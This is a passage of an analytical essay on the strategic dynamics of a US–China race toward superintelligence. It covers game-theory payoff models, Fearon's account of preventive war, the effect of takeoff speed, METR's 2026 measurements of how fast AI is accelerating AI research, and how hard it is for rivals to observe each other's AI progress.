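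Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which strengthens the pressure to compete. The final addition, accumulating risks that threaten both countries, could create the conditions for cooperation. These risks include misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and the spread of dangerous systems.

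The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how accumulating risk can make mutual restraint better than racing, although each player faces that risk separately. In each round, a player facing a safe rival gets 2.4 from unsafe development and 1 from safe development. Against an unsafe rival, the player gets 2 and 0.6 respectively. Two unsafe players therefore do better in a single round than two safe ones. Over the whole game, however, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their gains. If that risk exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by staying safe. Unsafe development still yields more in each round, so players need some way to hold each other to restraint.

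Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose comparison with nuclear first strikes came up in the discussion of MAIM, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Here *π* is the chance that AGI is safe when a country deploys it, *V* is the value of the prize, *D* is each country's loss in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of the project. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

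leader: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe. If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a country rushes to deploy for any prize above 20, but it gains relative to nobody deploying only if the prize is above 120. For any prize between 20 and 120, both countries rush to deploy even though the leader expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020.

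The two models make different assumptions about what a country's restraint can change. In Root's final game, the countries can still reduce the shared risk by holding back together, so a greater risk gives them more reason to cooperate. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that if one country waits, the other will deploy a system just as dangerous, so waiting protects nobody. Abraham and colleagues' model contains both situations. The prospect of a shared catastrophe discourages a country from accelerating first but no longer affects its choice once its rival has accelerated, so it is much better at preventing a race than at stopping one.

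Tan's result also depends on the assumption that the rival's system would be equally dangerous. Suppose a rival no longer under pressure would take more time and raise its chance of building a safe system from 0.5 to 0.7. The follower's expected loss then falls from 50 to 30, and the prize needed to justify rushing rises from 20 to 60. If *D* is 1,000, the prize needed rises to 420, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. But a country that distrusts its rival, putting its own chance of a safe system at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4, will rush for any prize, and a larger potential catastrophe strengthens its motive. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the leaders of AI companies who say they must reach the frontier before less careful competitors.

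Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race, because it would only raise each country's estimate of *D*. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a disaster could help if it happened before either country had accelerated and both governments drew the same lesson. Tan would rather change the payoffs, for instance by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the first example, that share would have to be about 45 percent to delay deployment until the two countries together could expect to benefit. The guarantee would also depend on a promise by the winner, which is hard to believe for the reasons Patell and Guest gave.

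### Cheats and doubters

Aschenbrenner and others object that a rival would cheat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a stronger version of this objection from the commentator Hunter Ash. He argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that on the safety advocates' own view, building superintelligence is the same as using it. If so, a state that honoured the agreement could not retaliate against one that cheated.

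*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds that fear of being left helpless gives a state reason to race only if its rival is racing. A state that cheats on a restrained rival trades peace for a gamble between victory and catastrophe. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of losing control is below 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the limit is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The harm to the rival does not affect this calculation.

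This reply depends on governments valuing survival far above dominance. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Their assumption that states mainly seek security is in tension with the Trump administration's stated aim of global dominance in AI.

Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be visible, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would be distinguishable from civilian AI. But companies now use enormous data centres for commercial models too, and Abecassis found it hard to separate AI research from ordinary commercial work. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Restraint based on counting data centres may therefore last for years but not permanently.

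A rival that sincerely doubts the danger is harder to deal with than one that cheats. Suppose that, in Abraham and colleagues' model, the United States puts the shared cost at 30 and China puts it at 10. China then accelerates no matter what the United States does. The United States knows this and accelerates too. If the US estimate is right, both end up with 30 when they could have had 60. Because one doubter is enough to start a race, it matters whether both governments believe in the danger and whether each knows that the other does. There is little evidence that they do. Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, are company heads, and neither runs a government. The forum post reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, though its author is unsure what to make of this.

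Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries publish their research on AI safety, even if they disagree about the danger. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that a country does not want a race.

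In these models, better safety makes racing more attractive. If research cut the shared cost from 30 to 10, two countries that trusted each other and could have got 60 each would instead both accelerate and get 50. But two countries that were going to race anyway would get 50 instead of 30. Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly worthwhile if an agreement is unlikely.

### Whether China is racing

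Rendall and colleagues think the United States may be preparing to race against a country that is not racing. They see little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, concludes that the story of such a contest comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that do much of the lobbying with earlier interest groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. They add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

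A government might prefer to race in secret, so its public behaviour is weak evidence of whether it will race, and the paper limits its claim to what China does in public. Chinese companies could also draw the country into a race that its leaders never chose. But the argument for racing depends heavily on how likely China is to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States races because it sees a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise do so. If the real figure is 5 percent, the American project doubles the risk it was meant to reduce. The project could also make the original estimate accurate, because China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

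## How takeoff speed, sudden jumps and the size of the lead change each incentive

Whether China races, attacks or waits will depend partly on how fast it expects American power to grow. Fearon (1995) explained how such expectations can lead to war in *Rationalist explanations for war*. War destroys wealth and lives, so in principle there is always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational governments might fail to reach it. Either they have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

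### A bargain nobody can enforce

Preventive war comes from a lack of trust that political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon imagines a state that is about to become stronger and will then be able to demand more. It would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest in the hope of avoiding an attack now, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Even a rival that expects no later attack may do this, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept. Neither side has to misjudge the other, since the war happens partly because both agree about which state is rising.

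In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise never to endanger Austria-Hungary by pressing too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

In his model, two states divide something of value every year. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. The declining state attacks when

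*δ* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *k* × (1 − *δ*)²,

where *k* is its cost of war and *δ* is how much it values next year compared with this one. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 a year, *δ* is 0.9, and war costs the declining state 2, which is a fifth of the goods' total value over time. If the rising state's chance goes from 50 to 70 percent in a single year, the left side is 0.13 and the right side 0.02, so the declining state attacks. It would do so even if the rising state handed over everything for that first year, because fighting is worth 3 to it and peace only 1.9.

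If the same rise takes four years, at five percentage points a year, the left side stays at or below zero in every year, and there is no war. The rising state can keep the peace by giving its rival 75 percent of the goods in the first year and slightly less in each of the next three. From the fifth year it keeps 90 percent for itself. The rival ends up just as weak, but it never loses more in a single year than a concession can make up for.

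This is the main theoretical reason to think that takeoff speed matters for war. It assumes that the two governments can trade concessions and that what they stand to lose can be divided. It also assumes that the rising state makes its concessions in advance, which the United States would have to do while it was still only slightly ahead.

AI makes the commitment problem worse because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the usual penalties for breaking a promise, as Patell and Guest warned. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to superintelligence, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain such an advantage. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and behind preemptive attacks that arise from a first-strike advantage. In both cases, a state cannot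 credibly promise not to use an advantage it will have, whether it gets that advantage by growing stronger or by attacking first.

### Danger, time and suspicion

A simpler calculation is easier to apply to AI. All its numbers are invented, and they serve only to show how the incentives work. Let *s* be the chance that waiting ends in defeat, *r* the share of that danger a strike would remove, *V* the loss if defeat comes, and *C* the expected cost of striking, including escalation. (In the condition used to discuss resilience, *s* and *r* stood for other things.) A strike pays when

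*s* × *r* × *V* > *C*.

With *V* at 100, *r* at 0.4 and *C* at 30, a government strikes only if it sees more than a 75 percent chance of defeat. At 50 percent it compares 20 with 30 and does not strike, while at 90 percent it compares 36 with 30 and strikes.

A government also needs enough time to decide and attack between a signal it can recognise and the rival's decisive advantage. If that gap is twelve months and deciding and attacking take three, the government has nine months to spare. If the gap is two months, it would have to start before the signal appears, acting on suspicion.

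A long window gives a frightened government a reason to wait. Suppose it puts the chance of defeat at 80 percent. Striking now gains it 32 − 30, or 2. If it can wait for proof, there is an 80 percent chance that the danger proves certain and a strike gains 10. There is a 20 percent chance that the danger proves to be nothing and the government avoids a pointless attack. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, four times as much as striking now. If the window will close before any proof arrives, waiting is worth nothing and the government strikes, even though its estimate of the danger is the same.

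The advantage of waiting shrinks if the target is getting harder to hit. In this example it disappears once *r* drops from 0.4 to about 0.33. A leader that buries its data centres during a long window therefore pushes its rival to decide sooner, unless the leader can finish burying them before the rival is ready to attack.

Both ends of the window are uncertain. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July. A foreign government would have far less information. Governments might also need more time to decide whether to strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological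 progress in a few years, during which governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. A cabinet dealing with new weapons and collapsing industries in the same month may not be able to decide on a strike within three months.

### What a lead is worth

A country gains from sprinting when the added chance of finishing first, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the value of the safety it gives up. If the prize is worth 80 and the lost safety is worth 12, sprinting has to raise that chance by more than 15 percentage points. If two countries are level, each has a 50 percent chance, and one that sprints alone might raise its chance to 75 percent. That gain is worth 20, so both are tempted to sprint. If one country is two years ahead, it might raise its chance from 95 to 98 percent by sprinting, a gain worth 2.4. Its rival might raise its own chance from 5 to 10 percent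 by sprinting, a gain worth 4. Both gains are well below 12, so neither country has much reason to sprint.

A wide lead therefore makes the race less intense in this example, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Its effect on the temptation to strike is less simple, because a wider lead changes *s* and *r* in opposite directions. Suppose a strike has a 60 percent chance of working and, if it works, sets the American project back six months. A successful strike would eliminate a three-month lead, but a lead that short poses little threat. The same strike would remove only a quarter of a two-year lead, which is much more threatening.

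| American lead | Chance that waiting ends in defeat (*s*) | Share of danger removed (*r*) | Loss averted | Strike at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.30 | 0.60 | 18 | No |
| 9 months | 0.80 | 0.40 | 32 | Yes |
| 24 months | 0.95 | 0.15 | 14 | No |

The middle row is the dangerous one, and a country that wants to extend its lead from a few months to two years, as Anthropic recommends, has to pass through it. The result would be different if danger did not shrink in proportion to the lead. For instance, if any lead of three months or more were decisive, a six-month setback would still leave a nine-month lead decisive, so a strike would be tempting only against leads of between three and nine months.

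Calendar time is also a poor measure of a lead once research speeds up, as MAIM's proponents stress. A lead that looks harmless while research is slow can become decisive when it accelerates, even if the lead stays the same number of months.

Model theft could keep the lead small and remove the reason to attack, but Delaney notes that a shortage of chips might leave China behind even with the same models.

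### Four shapes of takeoff

The same two calculations give different answers for different takeoff profiles.

| Takeoff profile | Crisis stability | Arms race stability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and steady | Fairly good: the danger grows in small steps and there is time to bargain | Moderate: constant pressure to keep up, but a sprint gains little |
| Fast and steady | Poor: the danger is plain and there is time to attack | Poor: each month of lead is worth more |
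| Sudden jump | Good if nobody expects it, very poor if governments do | Poor: nobody can tell when it is safe to slow down |
| Uneven across fields | Depends on which fields come first; misjudgement is likely | Mixed: smaller prizes, but more contests |

If a takeoff lasts ten years, a government might put its chance of defeat at 30 percent. A strike then averts a loss of 12, well short of the 30 needed to justify it. Mazarr expects a slow takeoff of this kind. A slow decline can still end badly, however, and a government that foresees the whole trend from the beginning may reject concessions offered a little at a time in return for not striking.

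A year-long takeoff without sudden jumps is worse for both crisis stability and arms race stability. The follower can see that it is losing and has nine months to act. The leader knows this, so it has reason to finish early.

A jump that takes two months leaves no time to respond, so one that nobody expected would not lead to preventive war. But a government that expects a jump has to decide beforehand whether to attack, and in the example it attacks as soon as its suspicion passes 75 percent, perhaps at a project that was never going to succeed. Expecting a jump also makes racing hard to stop. If the breakthrough comes by luck, each country's chance of finding it might depend on its share of the total effort. Doubling one country's effort would then raise its chance from a half to two thirds, a gain worth about 13 against a cost of 12. The margin is small, but the calculation is the same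 every month, and no lead is safe enough for a country to slow down.

When progress is uneven, the incentives depend on which fields advance first. AI that was good at mathematics and medicine would give a rival little cause for alarm. AI that was good at cyberattack would make strikes more effective, and raising *r* to 0.6 would lower the level of suspicion needed for an attack from 75 to 50 percent. If AI was good at AI research, progress would soon speed up to match one of the fast profiles.

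Unevenness also makes Fearon's other cause of war, private information, more likely to operate. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not prove its strength to the Russians without giving away its plans, so Russia refused to compromise with a country it thought would never dare to fight. If two countries lead in different fields of AI, each could easily think it is ahead overall, and each would keep its best evidence secret.

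### Whether the middle speed is the most dangerous

Delaney's reasoning suggests that takeoff speeds in the middle of the range are the most provocative, though he does not rank them himself. A takeoff that is too fast may catch China unawares, and one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff of months to years would probably be slow enough for China to notice and respond. The illustration shows the same pattern. A one-year takeoff leaves a long enough window and enough danger, while two months leaves no window and ten years leaves too little danger.

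This holds for a government that waits for a signal. A government that foresees a very fast takeoff has reason to attack before it starts, which moves the danger earlier without removing it. Delaney observes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, which suggests that few of them foresee such a takeoff. So for now, his reasoning describes China better than the objection does. It will describe China less well if the doubters change their minds, which the policies he lists for supporters of MAIM would encourage.

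"Months to years" is also too wide a range to treat as one case. A three-year takeoff leaves 33 months after the decision time, enough to collect evidence, try minor sabotage, and trade the kind of step-by-step concessions that prevent war in Fearon's model. A six-month takeoff leaves only three months. An attack is feasible in both cases, but a settlement is much more likely in the longer one. The worst speed is probably one that leaves just enough time to attack but too little to negotiate, which with these numbers means well under a year.

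### How each instability feeds the other

Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* also builds on Fearon and distinguishes two ways an AI takeoff could lead to war. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone would have an interest in maintaining. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders do not find it or do not trust it in time.

A faster takeoff worsens the commitment problem. Cotton-Barratt adds that if new weapons favoured offence, even a country well ahead could attack a weaker rival to stop it from developing something destructive. Speed also makes failure to navigate more likely, because national leaders would have to act on technologies they barely understood, with no similar case to learn from. Some might hold out for terms they wrongly thought they could get. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without anyone's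 support would have less reason to care how unpopular a war was.

The essay starts with a rough estimate that does not depend on takeoff speed, sudden jumps or the size of the lead. If all one knows is that AI will upset the present balance, a tenfold rise in the yearly risk of nuclear war might seem as likely as a tenfold fall. The average of the two is about five times today's risk, so uncertainty alone raises the expected risk. This estimate depends on the assumption that the rise and the fall are equally likely, and the rest of the essay offers arguments rather than evidence. Its most useful objection to the gradual version of Fearon's model is that national pride may make leaders refuse to trade away sovereignty for anything. A declining state that cannot be compensated has the same motive to fight whether its decline is fast or slow.

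Cotton-Barratt also says that a lasting slowdown would help but a temporary pause could backfire. If chips pile up during the pause, or some states keep working in secret, a steady takeoff can turn into a jump when the pause ends. A pause could still help if it was well timed and governments used it to reach a common view of their situation.

Racing makes a crisis more dangerous by leaving less time for decisions. In the earlier example, the decisive advantage came twelve months after the signal, and the rival needed three months to decide and act, which left nine to spare. Suppose racing cuts the twelve months to eight, and the leader, now afraid of sabotage, hides its work well enough that the rival recognises the signal two months late. The rival then has only three months to spare. It can regain some time by planning its attack in advance and requiring fewer people to approve it. If that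 cuts the time to decide and act from three months to one, the rival has five months to spare, but it is also much more likely to act on a mistake. The governments Schelling described did the same when they loosened their rules for launching missiles.

Fear of attack may in turn speed up the race, because the leader is safest once it has finished. Suppose each unit of racing creates one unit of fear, and each unit of fear adds *g* units of racing. If *g* is below 1, an initial push of 10 units grows to 10/(1 − *g*), which is 20 when *g* is 0.5 and 100 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, racing grows without limit. The same rule applies to oversensitive warning systems and Richardson's arms races, but here the feedback runs between crisis instability and arms race instability.

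MAIM's supporters in effect assume that *g* is negative, meaning that a government afraid of sabotage slows down. With *g* at −0.5, the same push would settle at about 7. In the exercises Abecassis described, both sides slowed down when sabotaged but kept going, and it is hard to tell whether fear or the damage itself slowed them. Nobody has measured *g* for real governments. It is probably negative for a leader that expects an attack to succeed and positive for one that thinks it can finish first, which would be another reason short windows are dangerous.

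Commercial rivalry can cause secrecy even without a military motive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, explaining that it could help other developers to move faster. A worried foreign government would most want to know the same information.

### How fast AI is improving

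Measurements from late 2026 suggest that progress is fast and uneven, with no sudden jump so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's largely software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, a country six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's models can, and a country a year ahead, about ten times as long.

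Those tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

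Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks give a false picture of real work. He compared benchmark extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff hand to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence that AI is far from taking over messy research projects, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which needs AI to speed up research but not to do all of it unaided.

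The leading companies differ on that question. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. METR found it likely that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

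Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He gave no measurement, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google.

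A doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute 1 unit a year and computing power still adds 1, algorithms must add 3 to double the total to 4. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers. If the two matter equally, tripling the output without more computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, estimates that researchers are sped up roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

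Cotra's calculation can support opposite conclusions. She stresses that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But if a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace, the need to run experiments is already slowing progress considerably. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A six-month lead would then equal 12 to 18 months of progress at the old pace.

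Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts further. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. They now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also think China could probably steal its training recipe, and perhaps the model itself, which would keep the American lead short. Much of their update rests on METR's study of one company, and most of the study's key evidence is secret.

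### Where the feedback could lead

Theory helps in judging whether to expect a fast, steady takeoff or a jump. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops with different delays. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. It can design better chips, but the results take many months because factories have to adopt the designs and produce a stock of new chips. It can also build more chip factories, which takes years.

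Progress in a loop speeds up if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. They cite an estimate that each doubling of software research yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 percent. The chance rises to about 75 percent with chip design included and about 90 percent with all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and war.

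The loops also affect which country would fear the other. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most of the computing power is, and could concentrate power in one country or even one company. China would then be the likely attacker. If software alone is not enough, the explosion would also require factories, mines and power plants. China builds those quickly, so the United States might be the country that fears falling behind. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "bumpy", software leaps ahead, stalls, and gives way to a slower industrial expansion. A government could attack during the leap because it fears being dominated, even though the stall would have prevented that without an attack.

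Mathematically, a sudden jump is a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. In the common model, the speed of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power, and any power above 1 produces such a curve. Other plausible formulas give growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date. For example, if the speed is proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

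Ord finds that the generation time, or how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, is decisive. However much better each model is than the last, the growth curve cannot become vertical unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July before METR's study of Anthropic, he said that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, though he considered one a credible possibility.

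Generation time also determines how much warning a rival gets. Suppose four generations of models separate the first clear signs of self-improvement from a decisive advantage, and a rival needs three months to decide and act. If each generation takes three months, the whole process takes a year. A rival that notices after the first generation has nine months left, so it still has six after it acts. If the first generation takes three months but each later one takes half as long as the one before, all four take under six months. A rival that notices after the first generation then has only about two and a half months left, which is less than the three it needs.

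On present evidence, the first case is closer to the truth. Training a new model still takes months, and experiments still need scarce computing power. Davidson and colleagues found that takeoff lasts months even on very aggressive assumptions. But developers can improve a model after its main training much faster than they can train a new one, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The most likely takeoff is therefore fast and uneven, with AI research among the first fields to advance and a window of some months that may be getting shorter.

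## What rivals can see of each other's AI progress

A government cannot use a window of some months unless it can tell when the window has opened. It might try to observe a rival's computing resources, what the rival's AI can do now, what its leaders intend, and how easily an attack could disrupt its AI project. In 2026, outsiders know a fair amount about computing resources and where an attack could hit, but much less about capability and intentions.

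### What outsiders know in 2026

A large data centre takes a long time to build, uses a lot of electricity and shows up in satellite photographs. Its advanced chips come from a few companies. Katzke and Futerman rely on such signs to expose a secret project, and Abecassis would draw his red line at chips and data centres for the same reason. But a photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model, running thousands of AI systems that do research or answering customers' questions.

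Capability is harder to judge. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, but the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is clear only when the company's internal models are included. That acceleration surprised many specialists, including METR's own team.

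The task lengths that Kinniment and colleagues published come from public models, so a foreign government that relies on them has outdated information. If a company holds a model back for four months while the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, its best internal model can handle tasks about twice as long as its best public one can.

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Someone has to do each task or estimate how long a skilled person would take, which gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Many research skills also lack a clear test. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where it can take a long time to find out whether the choice was good. A rival worried about an intelligence explosion would particularly want to know whether AI can make such choices.

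AI-run research inside a company is the hardest of all to observe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training and headcount. They concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. At those speeds, a six-month lead would be worth about 8 or 18 months of progress at the old pace. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A spy who stole the same documents would also have trouble interpreting them.

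Intentions are even harder to observe. All the major American labs have said they aim for AGI or superintelligence, while the top Chinese labs speak of a national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A rival can't learn from either kind of statement what the other government would do with a large lead, and that government may not have decided.

A project's vulnerability is partly visible to rivals. An attacker can find a data centre and its power lines on a map, but may not know whether the company keeps copies of its models elsewhere or how soon the company could resume work. Those details largely determine whether a strike would be worth the risk.

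### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that such gaps could cause deterrence by sabotage to fail, because MAIM requires each country to notice a rival's dash for superintelligence in time and to recognise when there isn't one. In his example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed warning, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

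Arnold also cites a real case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost much less to develop and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The case shows that counting chips can miss progress in algorithms. It is a mild example of a missed warning, though, because DeepSeek published the model and R1 gave China no decisive advantage.

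False alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of real dashes and in 10 percent of cases without one. If analysts initially think a dash is 5 percent likely, seeing the sign raises their estimate to only 32 percent. A second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise it to 81 percent. The government in the earlier example attacks when it sees a more than 75 percent chance of defeat, so two signs would be enough if it equates a dash with defeat. But chip orders, new power lines and cooling equipment would all appear together if China were building a cloud service, so analysts who treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident that they were seeing a dash.

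Having many projects to watch also makes a false alarm more likely. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. If, in a given year, Chinese analysts had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about any one lab, they would have a 46 percent chance of raising at least one across twelve labs.

Arnold thinks China has found it easier to track American AI progress than the reverse, because security at Western labs is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can study the models that Chinese firms release openly, though these may no longer include their best ones.

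Spying could cause a crisis. An agent who copies files to find out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be stealing the means to build it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent intended. A state that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower. States can also exaggerate their progress, as Khrushchev did with the Soviet missile programme in the 1950s to intimidate the United States. Analysts therefore can't correct for deception by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

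Arnold's most alarming claim is that uncertainty could set off a preemptive spiral, in which each side attacks the other's AI project because it expects the other to strike first. This is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because sabotaging a rival's data centres does little to protect one's own. The more plausible danger is that a government with poor information attacks because it considers the risk of missing a rival's breakthrough too great.

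*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipated part of this criticism. It calls for states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve consumers, and predicts that AI will help with verification once development is less centralised. Arnold answers that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the hair-trigger objection also applies here: governments would misread each other whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on governments attacking at the right moment, so errors do more damage to it than to a strategy of resilience.

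The objection about speed is somewhat weaker now than when Arnold wrote. He quotes Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, but the evidence from 2026 points to one lasting months. In that time a government can check a suspicion or start with mild sabotage, though it still has to know what to look for.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 the public learned of an important AI capability well after the companies and the US government did. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They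 named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Foreign governments could not have learned of this by counting chips, because the models that found the weaknesses presumably ran in the same kind of data centre as any other model. No outsider could test those models either. The companies withheld the dates, so a rival cannot tell how long the US government has known or how far the unreleased models were ahead of public ones.

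Official warnings made the findings harder to interpret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies" had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. SI is the agencies' abbreviation for Super Intelligence, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

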